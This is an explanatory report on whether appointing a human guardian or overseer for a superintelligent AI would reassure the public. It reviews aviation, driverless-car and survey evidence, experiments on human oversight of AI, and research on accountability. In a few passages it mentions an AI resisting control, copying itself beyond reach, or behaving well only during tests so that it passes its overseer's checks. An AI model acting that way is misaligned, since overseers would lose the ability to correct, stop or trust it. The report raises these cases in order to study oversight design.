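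Pilots still have plenty to do during the other hours, such as watching the instruments and deciding whether to divert around a storm. But this is monitoring, which people can be bad at. Rice and Winter give the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed sensors failed and the autopilot turned itself off. The pilots could not work out what was happening in time to recover.

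Rice and Winter think people would feel better about automated flight if they knew more about its benefits, such as reliable warning systems that prevent collisions. Some people might, but others might be less reassured by pilots once they learned how little of the flying pilots do. People who picture a guardian approving every decision an AI makes could be disappointed in the same way.

In a larger 2018 study, Rice and Winter also found that just under 30% of US consumers were willing to fly on an autonomous airliner, while about 60% were unwilling. Stewart and Harris cite earlier surveys in which 10.5% (2003) and 34.8% (2015) of respondents were willing. The questions and samples differed, so willingness may not have fallen after 2015. The figures suggest that most people have continued to want a pilot on board, even though automation already does most of the flying.

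### Driverless cars

Evidence on safety drivers, who sit in a self-driving vehicle and can take over, is more limited than evidence on pilots. Janotta and Hogreve cite two studies from 2018 in which people were less willing to ride in autonomous buses than in buses with human supervision. They also cite research in which people worried about having no staff on board shared vehicles, especially at night. These people may have wanted protection from other passengers as much as from the vehicle. A remote operator could stop the vehicle but might not be much help if one passenger attacked another.

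The surveys on driverless cars cover fear more directly. AAA, an American motoring organisation, has asked people for several years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reported in March 2017 that 78% were afraid, the same as a year earlier. However, Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) puts the 2017 figure at 63% and the 2019 figure at more than 70%. AAA attributed the increase to highly publicised crashes, according to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*.

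FI Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that the figure was 61% by January 2025, down from 66% a year earlier. Kelley Blue Book, a car-buying guide, reports a margin of error of 4.4 points for the 2025 survey. If the 2024 survey was about the same size, the margin of error for the difference is about six points, so the five-point fall is uncertain. Fear in 2025 was much lower than in the early 2017 survey, but about the same as in the other 2017 survey.

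Most people had never ridden in a driverless car, so these surveys cannot show how fear changes after a ride. In *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) compares riders with non-riders using a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. Among riders, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of non-riders. Overall, 71% would be uncomfortable.

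As with using AI, people who are less afraid may be more willing to try a ride. But if rides changed no one's mind, very comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely as others to have taken one to produce this pattern. They are probably more likely to have done so, but perhaps not by that much, so the experience may well have some effect.

If experience reduces fear, it may do so even when no human is visibly in charge. Twenty uneventful rides in a driverless car give a passenger some evidence that the car is safe, whether or not someone was monitoring it remotely.

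### Automatic lifts

Automatic lifts (elevators) are a popular example of how people came to trust a machine. In the usual story, lifts without operators were available by about 1900, but for decades passengers were too frightened to use them. A strike by New York's lift operators in 1945 then made building owners keen to replace the operators, and manufacturers won passengers over with stop buttons, emergency telephones and recorded voices.

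The evidence for the last part is thin and anecdotal. Nobody seems to have measured passengers' fear before and after these features appeared. To test the claim, historians would need evidence such as complaints to building managers, or a comparison of lifts with and without telephones.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. Automatic lifts could save owners an attendant's wages, and office workers on the twentieth floor had little choice but to use whatever lift the building had. They might have been afraid at first and got used to it after a few hundred safe journeys. In that case, people accepted automatic lifts before they became less afraid of them, and the stop button may have had little effect on either.

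Even if the popular story is true, it only partly supports the guardian proposal. The attendant was the responsible human, and people came to accept lifts after the attendant was gone. The stop button gave passengers control, which a guardian for a superintelligence would not do. The telephone is a closer comparison, because it let passengers reach somebody whose job was to help them.

### Separating the human from everything else

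We cannot tell from the history of these technologies how much the human in charge reassured the public, because that human came with other safeguards. Stewart and Harris explain that US rules require at least two pilots on an airliner. Airlines therefore built their safety record with two pilots on board and regulators watching. Someone who boards a plane calmly might be relying on the pilots, the record, the regulators or the memory of previous flights.

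Experiments are more useful here because they can change only whether a pilot is present. They suggest that having a human on board increases trust and willingness to fly, at least when people compare the options directly. In the virtual reality experiment, which didn't ask people to compare them, the increase in trust was modest.

A good safety record probably matters too, but it seems that it must come from the same kind of machine. Kim and Zhang told respondents that aeroplanes cause about 0.05 deaths per billion kilometres, compared with 3.1 for private cars, and that air taxis should be as safe as aeroplanes before they go into service. Even so, only about 31% were willing to use an autonomous air taxi. There was no comparison group that did not read these figures, so we can't tell whether they helped. Stewart and Harris's focus groups wanted results from test flights and an explanation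 of the back-up plan. In the 2015 survey they cite, passengers expected to see autonomous cargo planes fly safely for a substantial time first.

Personal benefit can make people accept a risk without making them less afraid of it. Some focus group members would fly with a single pilot for a cheaper ticket, while another would "rather pay more and be super safe". One person said that good meals and a reclining seat would ease their safety concerns, so comfort may sometimes reduce the fear itself.

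A regulator can reassure people who trust it, but the Nevada case shows that a responsible authority can do little to reassure people who do not. If the same department had put a named official in charge of Yucca Mountain, most Nevadans would probably have seen that person as the department's representative rather than their own.

### The limits of the analogy

None of these technologies had goals of its own. An autopilot can fail, but it doesn't try to stop the pilot from switching it off. People who fear an autonomous superintelligence often worry that it would resist control.

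Operators could also usually understand these machines and stop them, but even a fairly simple failure in an automated system can defeat trained people who have only minutes to respond, as happened on Flight 447. A pilot can at least take over because a pilot knows how to fly. The guardian of a superintelligence could not do the system's work, and might not be able to tell whether the system was doing it safely.

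People could also choose whether to use some of these technologies. A nervous passenger can take the train, and a cautious one can wait until other people have used driverless cars for ten years. A superintelligence could affect people who never agreed to use it.

In these respects, nuclear waste is a better comparison than aircraft. People near Yucca Mountain could avoid the risk only by moving away, most could not check the engineering, and many feared a catastrophe that experts considered very unlikely. It is also the case where having a responsible authority reassured people least.

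## Does adding a human overseer make people accept AI?

Adding a human to an AI system usually makes people slightly more willing to accept it, but in some experiments it made no detectable difference. When researchers varied both human involvement and accuracy, accuracy mattered more. People may react more strongly to hearing that a system has no safeguards than to hearing that it has them. The experiments measured acceptance and trust, not fear, so they don't show whether an overseer reassures people.

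To judge the guardian proposal, we need to compare how people respond to an AI system working alone and to the same system supervised by a human. Many studies instead compare a human working alone with a human who uses AI. Someone who prefers a doctor to a chatbot may still see no difference between a chatbot working alone and one supervised by a doctor.

### Human involvement, accuracy and cost

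In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe something as a list of features, vary each feature at random, and ask people to rate the versions or choose between them. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one changes people's answers, averaged over the others.

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, used this method with 2,143 people in the United Kingdom in December 2019. Participants chose between pairs of systems for processing work visas. They then did the same for residents' parking permits, under rules that gave officials either little or a lot of discretion. Every system used AI, but the algorithm's share of the decision ranged from 25% to 100%.

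The table shows how each change affected the chance that people would choose a system, in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision rises from none to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share rises from none to 50% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Human share rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
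| Cost per application rises from £10 to the highest level (£1,000 for visas, £100 for parking) | −20 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants lose the right to appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

The clearest effect of human involvement was the four-point increase for visas. Horvath and colleagues report that the three-point increase for parking was significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard that a feature with no effect would meet one time in ten. They also found, again only at the 10% level, that people preferred just a little human involvement when officials had a lot of discretion. That preference is plausible, since an applicant might worry about favouritism, but the evidence for it is weak.

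These figures give a rough estimate of how much accuracy people would give up to have a human involved. For visas, raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 90% was worth 8 points, so letting officials make three-quarters of the decision was worth about as much as 5 percentage points of accuracy. If involving officials lowered accuracy by much more than that, people would apparently prefer not to involve them.

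In all three tasks, the right to appeal mattered more than any amount of human involvement. People may care more about being able to get a bad decision reversed than about a human helping to make it. However, the descriptions did not specify who would hear the appeal.

Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to matter more when the algorithm was less accurate, because a person could correct its mistakes. They found little evidence of this. Participants may have liked having a human involved without thinking of that human as a check on errors, although the experiment could have missed a small effect.

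People who preferred dealing with officials to using an app were the most interested in human involvement. They chose visa systems 54% of the time when humans made most of the decision and 47% of the time when the algorithm made all of it. For people who liked using apps, the amount of human involvement made little difference.

This experiment has two limitations as a test of oversight. First, even when the algorithm made the whole decision, an administrator processed the application, so the experiment varied how much the human decided rather than whether a human was involved. Second, participants had to choose one system from each pair, so someone who objected to any use of AI in visa decisions would still have "accepted" one.

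Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, avoided both problems by asking people to rate each system and by including systems with no human involved. They surveyed 1,008 Americans in October 2022 about armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. Each system was run by a human, ran itself with no human oversight, or could switch between the two. People rated their support for and trust in each system from 1 to 5.

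Compared with human control, full autonomy reduced support by 0.13 points and trust by 0.12. Shared control did about as well as human control. Adding a human to a fully autonomous system raised support by about 0.16 points, or roughly 0.13 standard deviations. Raising the system's precision from 85% to 99% increased support by 0.39 points. By the same rough method as before, adding a human had the same effect as raising precision by six or seven percentage points, close to the estimate for visas.

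Shared control is the closest of the three to a guardian, and people liked it about as much as having a human do everything, which is encouraging for the proposal. But support exceeded trust by about 5% of the scale at every level of autonomy, so some people supported systems they did not trust, and adding a human didn't narrow the gap.

Both surveys took place before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer people had used a capable AI system. The errors they described were also ordinary, such as a wrong visa decision. People might give up much more accuracy to have a human in charge of a system that could kill everyone.

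### Trust and following advice

Naomi Aoki (2021), an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, found in an online experiment that people trusted AI-assisted care plans more when she assured them that humans would still take part in the decision. A guardian would offer the public a similar assurance.

A field experiment suggests that human involvement can also change what people do. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built a machine learning model that gave advice on investing in personal loans. Working with one of Germany's largest savings banks, they had the bank's advisers review the model's recommendations and make the final decision on the advice. The advisers changed the type of advice but did not make it worse on average.

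Customers visiting a bank branch received money to invest and made initial decisions. Yang and colleagues then randomly gave each customer one of three kinds of advice: advice from an AI alone, joint advice from the AI and a banker, or joint advice with a label that mentioned only the banker. Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier investments, and were better off financially as a result.

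The reason seems to have been emotional trust rather than a judgement about quality. Customers followed the joint advice about as closely whether or not the label mentioned the AI, so they apparently did not think that a banker and an AI made an especially good team. In a further online experiment, the researchers found no evidence that people followed the joint advice because they thought it was better, but the results suggested that a banker's involvement increased their emotional trust in the source.

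However, customers who received the AI's advice got different recommendations from those who received the joint advice. If the bankers replaced some surprising recommendations with more familiar ones, customers might have followed those more readily whatever the label said. Comparing the two labels for the joint advice avoids this problem, but it tests the effect of hiding the AI rather than adding a human.

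*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by researchers who study oversight, uses an imaginary hospital to illustrate how a human's mere presence could falsely reassure people. Doctors at the hospital approve treatment plans written by an AI. Patients may trust the plans more because they expect the doctor to be able to explain or change them, even if the doctor can do neither.

The article also lists more specific reasons why people might want a human involved. They may expect the human to prevent errors, consider their individual circumstances, listen to their objections, or answer for the decision if it goes wrong. Some of these benefits require being able to talk to the human, as patients can with a doctor, and hardly anyone could expect that with the overseer of a superintelligence.

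In-Mind says there is strong evidence that adding a human can make people more willing to adopt AI. However, it cites two works to show that people are more comfortable with a human involved, and one of them, a study of medical advice, found no detectable benefit from involving a doctor.

### Experiments in which the human added little

For *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two experiments in which all participants read the same four exchanges with a digital health service, about stopping smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux disease. The researchers attributed the answers to a doctor, to an AI, or to both. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them, so "both" was the true label.

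The first experiment had 1,050 participants from about 60 countries. They rated advice labelled as coming from a doctor as more reliable and more empathetic than advice labelled as coming from an AI or from an AI and a doctor together. The differences were between 0.26 and 0.29 standard deviations. Advice with the joint label scored no better than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone.

The second experiment, with 1,230 adults in the United Kingdom, produced the same pattern. Its joint label said that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented the chatbot's answers. People were also at least 0.31 standard deviations less willing to follow advice that involved AI, whether or not a doctor had revised it.

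At the end, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers. About 23% did so when the service combined a doctor and an AI, compared with 19% when it was either one alone. These differences could easily be due to chance, which suggests that people who rate AI advice lower may be just as curious about the service that provides it.

The doctor may have made a small difference that the experiments missed. With 350 people in each group, the first experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, roughly the size of the effect on support in the study by Kreps and colleagues. The two results may therefore be compatible, since a human overseer might also slightly improve people's opinion of AI medical advice, but not by enough to make them rate it as highly as a doctor's own advice.

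Working with AI may even damage the human's reputation. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if a description of the doctor mentioned AI use, even for administrative work. Their willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when the description did not mention AI, and between 3.15 and 3.32 when it did.

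A respected judge or scientist who became the guardian of an AI system might lose some respect in the same way. But these doctors used AI in their own work, which could make them look less skilled. People may see someone whose job is to restrain an AI quite differently.

The least favourable result comes from *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), a paper in *Psychology and Marketing* about investment research written by AI. In its first experiment, people read identical reports with one of four labels: a human, a "black-box" AI, a "glass-box" AI, or an AI under human supervision. Human-supervised AI was rated least credible, though the label had only small effects on credibility and none on how people invested.

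All the effects were small, so this is better evidence that supervision did not help much than that it did harm. The label may have reminded people that mistakes were possible without showing that anyone had found and corrected them.

The paper's second experiment examined five beliefs that could explain why a report's source affects its credibility. The most important was perceived oversight adequacy, the belief that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it". This result comes from mediation analysis, which has the same weakness here as in the robot experiments. People who already found a report credible may have assumed that someone competent had checked it.

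If the paper is right, merely announcing that a guardian exists would do little. The public would need reasons to believe that the guardian was qualified to check the system and had done so. For example, "a senior engineer tested the system for six weeks and rejected two earlier versions" might be more convincing than "a human supervises this system", though the paper did not test statements like these.

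### What people assume when told nothing

The effect of adding an overseer also depends on what people already assume. Someone who thinks a human is in charge learns little from being told so, but may be alarmed to learn that nobody is.

The results of an experiment on AI welfare fit this idea. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed American adults and AI researchers in May 2024. They asked people to imagine working at a technology company ten years in the future and having come to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning that it could feel and perceive.

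One group received no further information. Another read that there were no safeguards or norms to reduce the chance of the AI having negative or painful experiences, and a third read that there were. Everyone then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support).

Across both samples, people told there were no safeguards gave ratings about 0.90 points lower than people told nothing about safeguards. Telling people there were safeguards made no statistically significant difference. Among the public, 42% supported the project when told nothing about safeguards, 21% when told there were none, and 48% when told there were some.

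Mentioning safeguards may still help slightly. The public's average rating was 0.21 points higher when people were told about safeguards than when they were told nothing, with a margin of error of about 0.24 points. Even at the top of that range, the benefit would be smaller than the 0.74-point drop from hearing that there were no safeguards.

People may have assumed that a large company would have some safeguards. But the group that received no information also read nothing about the AI being in pain, so part of the drop could have come from the idea of suffering rather than from learning that the company had done nothing about it. The description of the safeguards raised the same idea, which could have offset some of their benefit.

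This experiment is also only a loose analogy for a guardian. The safeguards protected the AI from suffering rather than people from the AI, and the description did not mention a human overseer. The experiment measured support for a company's project, which someone could give while still fearing what the AI might do.

If the same pattern held for human oversight, announcing a human overseer would reassure few of the people who already assumed someone was in control. It might reassure more of those who had just learned otherwise, for example from news that AI agents had escaped from a test.

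### Why the results differ

The studies may disagree partly because their comparison groups differed. Kreps and colleagues described a fully autonomous system as having no human in the loop, and Horvath and colleagues stated that the algorithm made 100% of the decision. Both studies found some benefit from human involvement. In their second experiment, Reis and colleagues described the AI only as an AI-supported chatbot, so some participants may have assumed that doctors checked its answers.

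This cannot be the whole explanation. Aoki found that assuring people of human involvement increased their trust compared with giving no assurance. If people already assumed that humans were involved, the assurance should have made little difference. Reis and colleagues suggest that the wording also matters, and that people may trust a combination of human and AI more if it is clear that the human makes the decision. A doctor described as having "revised and supplemented" a chatbot's answers could sound more like an editor than the person in charge.

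The task also matters, and people may not want a human involved in every use of AI. In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues described AI as either enhancing human judgement or replacing it. For social media moderation, support was about nine percentage points higher when AI enhanced human judgement, but for drones it was higher when AI replaced it. The researchers suggest that some people may not know how drones work, or may be more open to autonomous drones than most scholars believe.

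People might value an overseer more when the stakes are higher. The bank's customers relied on human involvement most when an investment was risky, and the clearest effect in the permit study was for visas, which matter much more to an applicant than parking permits. But visas differ from parking permits in other ways, and most British participants would never need a British visa. Losing money on a risky investment is also far less serious than the danger people associate with superintelligence.

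When the stakes are high, people may also pay more attention to the advice itself. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 American adults health advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the nurse's advice more credible, but whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much. Surprising advice lost more credibility when it was about chest pain than about diet, even though it was accurate in both cases.

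This experiment did not include a supervised AI, so it cannot show whether a human's approval would have made the surprising advice more credible. That matters for a guardian because a superintelligence might often recommend things that seem wrong to ordinary people. If its guardian approved a plan that sounded dangerous, some people might trust the plan more, and others might trust the guardian less.

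People also disagree about which humans are competent. In the same experiment, people who were more sceptical of medicine tended to see the human nurse as less competent and the AI nurse as more competent. A doctor who supervised a medical AI might reassure most patients but make these sceptics trust the AI less.

The two studies of investment advice differ on whether people respond to an overseer's competence at all. The study in *Psychology and Marketing* found that belief in competent review mattered most, while Yang and colleagues found that a banker's involvement worked mainly through emotion. This may be partly because the bank's customers were in a branch of their own bank, where they could associate the advice with familiar staff, whereas a label on a report gives people much less to respond to emotionally.

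If reassurance depends mostly on feeling, the guardian's likeability may matter more than their ability. If it depends mostly on a belief in competent review, honest evidence about the guardian's work should help, but a false claim that an expert had checked the system could reassure people just as well until someone exposed it.

### What the experiments measured

The researchers measured choices, support, trust, perceived fairness, credibility and whether people followed advice. Kreps and colleagues did ask about a "fear of missing out", but this meant worrying about not using a technology that others use. Emotional trust, which Yang and colleagues measured, comes closest to reassurance, but a customer can feel comfortable with a banker's advice without having been afraid of the AI.

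A patient might accept an AI's treatment plan because a doctor had approved it and still be as afraid of AI as before.

Researchers could test this directly by describing the same autonomous AI system to four groups of people. One group would read nothing about oversight, and another would read that no human could stop the system. A third would read that a guardian was in charge, and a fourth would also read what the guardian had checked and how. Everyone would then report how afraid they were of it.

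Comparing the first three groups would show whether a guardian reduces fear below its usual level or only prevents the alarm people feel when they hear that nobody is in control. The fourth group would show whether evidence of competent review adds anything. If the effects were about 0.13 standard deviations, each group would need roughly 930 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between any two groups.

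## Does it matter that the overseer can be held to account?

People seem to care a great deal about who is responsible for an AI system's decisions, and they value the right to appeal those decisions. The studies that found this did not test whether accountability or a right to appeal makes people less afraid. After a catastrophe, punishment and compensation would come too late, so an overseer would have to answer for how they do the job before anything goes wrong. Accountability can backfire by making overseers defensive or giving a company somebody to blame.

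An overseer can be present without being accountable, as when a technician watches an AI system overnight but nobody would ever ask why she ignored an alarm. A government minister who never sees the system can still be accountable for it, because he may have to resign over it. The experiments that added a human to an AI system mostly varied whether that person was present or how much of the decision was theirs. Participants learned little about what would happen to the person after a mistake.

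A human's presence could even make it harder for victims to get compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on liability for harm from AI. According to Laux, the draft appeared not to apply if a human overseer intervened between the AI's output and the damage, so a company might have escaped some claims by adding an overseer. (The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.)

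### How accountability could reassure

People may expect an overseer to take more care if a mistake could end the overseer's career or lead to prison. They may also like to know that victims would have someone to turn to. For example, a patient injured by a treatment that an AI chose, and who wants an explanation or compensation, could start by asking the responsible person.

Appointing a guardian may also suggest that an institution backs the system. According to Harper and Weber, public trust depends partly on benevolence, the belief that an institution cares about citizens' welfare. A careless company would be less willing to let an outside body fine it and remove its guardian, because doing so is a real risk. Publishing a guardian's name on a website carries almost no risk, though some people may find it just as comforting.

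### When nobody can undo the harm

Compensation works best for harm that money can repair, such as a lost investment. It works less well for a death, although it can still support the family. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it.

The threat of punishment can influence a guardian before any harm occurs, but it adds little in the worst cases. A guardian who thinks a mistake could cause human extinction already has a very strong personal reason to avoid it, and no court would be left to punish them. In a disaster that people survive, the punishment cannot increase in proportion to the damage. Someone who owns $10 million and causes $100 million of damage can lose everything they own, but would lose no more if the damage were $1 trillion.

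Penalties can still help if they apply to conduct rather than to disasters. A pilot who turns up drunk can lose their licence even when every flight has landed safely. Similarly, a regulator could dismiss a guardian for skipping a shutdown test, even if nothing had gone wrong.

Process accountability means judging people on how they work, while outcome accountability means judging them on results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of research on managing employees, describes experiments that emphasise the benefits of judging process, but also points out blind spots in that research. One danger is that a guardian judged on process could complete every required test on a system that behaves well only during tests.

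An institution's backing can also reassure people before any harm occurs, but their trust is warranted only if the institution has checked the system it backs.

### Experiments on responsibility and the right to appeal

In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) varied responsibility separately from an AI system's other features. They asked 1,027 Danish adults to imagine needing a diagnosis or treatment and to choose one of three AI systems, or none. Each person made 12 choices. The systems differed in six ways, including whether a doctor or the system was responsible for the final decision.

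Responsibility for the decision mattered most (46.8% of the total weight), followed by whether anyone could explain the decision (27.3%), testing for discrimination (14.8%), and performance (6.6%). Making a doctor responsible instead of the system mattered about six times as much as improving the system from "equally good" as a doctor to "significantly better".

This seems to conflict with the study of visas and parking permits, in which accuracy mattered much more than human involvement. But none of the Danish systems performed worse than a doctor, and Ploug and colleagues say that performance would probably have mattered more if some had. People may care most about accuracy until a system is as good as a human, and more about responsibility after that.

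*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the survey for 596 people in Singapore. Responsibility again had the largest weight, but at 31.5% it was only slightly ahead of explainability, at 27.7%.

Neither survey isolates the effect of accountability. Participants who were told that the doctor was responsible probably also assumed that a doctor had made or checked the decision, so they may have wanted the doctor's involvement rather than accountability. The alternative, "the system is responsible", may also have sounded as if nobody was, because an AI system has no licence to lose. About nine in ten participants in each country had some or a lot of trust in doctors, so an overseer from a less trusted profession might appeal to them less.

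Both surveys also asked about fear of AI. In Denmark, 37% of people at least somewhat believed that AI would lead to "loss of control to machines", as did 45% in Singapore. Neither study found that the most fearful people gave more weight to having a responsible doctor, though they should have if people wanted one because AI frightened them. However, the fear scale also covered unemployment and surveillance, which a responsible doctor could do nothing about.

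The evidence on appeals is more consistent. In the permit study, the right to appeal mattered more to people than human involvement. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites another study in which people saw the process as fairer when they could contest decisions, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had the same effect.

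According to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), research on procedural justice shows that people find an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it than when a new one does. A guardian who ruled on complaints about their own decisions might therefore satisfy few people.

An appeal can reverse a visa refusal, but it cannot undo the escape of a dangerous system. The closest equivalent to an appeal would be a right to object before the system starts running or gains new powers.

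An experiment could fairly easily isolate the effect of accountability. All participants would read about the same guardian with the power to stop an AI system. Half would also read that an independent regulator could question and dismiss the guardian, and the other half that nobody could. Any difference in fear between the two groups would then come from accountability rather than from the guardian's presence.

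### Does accountability make overseers more careful?

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how people make decisions when they expect to have to justify them. Accountability reduced bias in some conditions, but had no effect or increased it in others.

People thought more carefully and self-critically mainly when they knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience had a legitimate reason to ask, cared about accuracy, and judged how people reached a decision rather than how it turned out. People who learned only after making a decision that they had to explain it tended to defend it instead.

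A guardian who works for the system's developer would not meet some of these conditions. The guardian would know that their employer wanted to release the system, and might look for reasons to agree. In an interview with Beck (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that accountability almost always influences people's decisions, but "it's not always good".

*Do the Right Thing* found something similar in a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, but it could also encourage them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. Hall (2015), a review of research on accountability at work, also links accountability to wasted resources, poor performance evaluations and more stereotyping of older people.

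What a guardian can be punished for also matters. A guardian who can lose their job only for a disaster may shut the system down at every odd result, while one who can lose it only for costly shutdowns may wait too long. People who fear AI would presumably prefer needless shutdowns to late ones, but the developer's shareholders might not.

Spy agencies have a similar problem with missed threats and false alarms. After intelligence failures over the 11 September 2001 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons, some critics wanted analysts to be more accountable. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends testing any reform in controlled trials first. The same advice would suit guardians, who could practise on weaker AI systems while researchers compared different rules.

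### Blame without control

An accountable human may end up taking the blame for something they could not control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the nearest human operator takes the blame, the technology's reputation is protected.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Even so, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* less than two weeks later blamed the accident mainly on human error.

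Rules can have the same effect. On Air France Flight 447, the pilots had to take over suddenly from an automated system that normally did most of the flying. Elish explains that, under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as having worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails to cope, the failure is officially the pilot's alone.

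In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver had been looking down, possibly at a video. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but she did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

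Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer received most of the blame. Elish points out that the technician could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. A superintelligence's guardian would be much easier to blame, since the public would already know the guardian's name when the news broke.

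These are selected accidents, and Elish studied media coverage and official reports rather than public opinion. She also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. But experiments partly support her. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about fatal crashes where a human and a machine shared control. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

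The label given to an AI system may make little difference to how much people blame it. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), about 480 people read about an AI system in a car, and calling it "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" had no detectable effect on how accountable or blameworthy they thought it was. It is less clear how people would divide blame if there were also a separate overseer. Hou and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for harm, but did not include an overseer.

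A guardian with no real control might reassure people until the first accident. If they then learned that the guardian could not have prevented it, they would have reason to distrust every similar guardian. To avoid this, guardians would need information and authority to match their liability, and developers would have to answer for faults in the design. Elish still thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because society cannot hold machines accountable in the same way.

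### Accountability that damages trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a different objection in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that targets and audits in British public services could damage the trust they were meant to restore, because professionals start to work toward whatever auditors measure and answer to regulators and ministries more than to the public. A hospital with a target for waiting times, for instance, might treat the easiest patients first.

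A guardian could have the same problem. If a regulator counted how many AI decisions the guardian reviewed each month, the quickest way to score well would be to approve them without reading them.

O'Neill wanted better accountability rather than none. She favoured leaving professionals some room for judgement and having independent people with enough time and experience assess their work. For a guardian, this could mean a few experts closely examining a small number of important decisions and publishing their findings. Her examples were mostly doctors, teachers and other professionals whose mistakes rarely threaten a whole society. When mistakes might do so, the public could reasonably want more checks than she would recommend for a school, even if some of those checks annoyed the guardian.

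### Guardians who deny, die or disappear

A guardian could say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody could have foreseen what the system did. This is often a good legal defence, because negligence usually depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. Legislators could remove the defence by imposing strict liability, which applies even to unforeseeable harm. Many countries already impose it on people who keep dangerous animals.

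But holding the guardian strictly liable would make them the kind of scapegoat Elish describes. It might be fairer to hold the company strictly liable for damage and the guardian personally liable only for their own conduct, such as ignoring an alarm.

A guardian may also no longer exist. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, investigators will find no responsible person. A living owner can be out of reach too, for example behind a chain of shell companies in another country.

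One comparison is with maritime law, because shipowners have long been hard to reach. A court can arrest a ship, hear a case against the ship itself, and sell it to pay the victims. Courts could similarly seize an AI system's money or "arrest" its core software. This might work for a trading program, but a court could not arrest a superintelligence that nobody could stop. Unlike a ship, an AI system might also copy itself elsewhere.

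A simpler precaution is to assign the duty to an office rather than a person, with a deputy who can take over immediately. Developers could also design the system to halt unless the current guardian regularly renews its permission to run. That would deal with a guardian's death, provided the system could not get around the halt.

### Building distrust into oversight

Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes fail because they lack the necessary skill, are bored, are short of time or want to please a client. He therefore wants institutions to build in distrust of overseers. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democratic governments partly because elections and independent courts guard against bad rulers.

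The table gives Laux's six principles and how each could apply to a guardian.

| Principle | What it could mean for a guardian |
|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence, preferably from experiments, that the guardian can do the job |
| Periodical mandates | Regular rotation of the auditors who check the guardian, so that they do not depend on one client |
| Collective decisions | Several people must agree, in case one is biased or corrupt |
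| Limited competence of institutions | Separate bodies check one another, and none has all the power |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can complain, appeal or sue if oversight fails |
| Transparency | The public can find out whether the oversight is real and how well it works |

Justification and transparency are the best replies to Elish, because an overseer who controlled nothing would fail the test and the public would find out. Laux notes that companies have an incentive to make human involvement look more real than it is.

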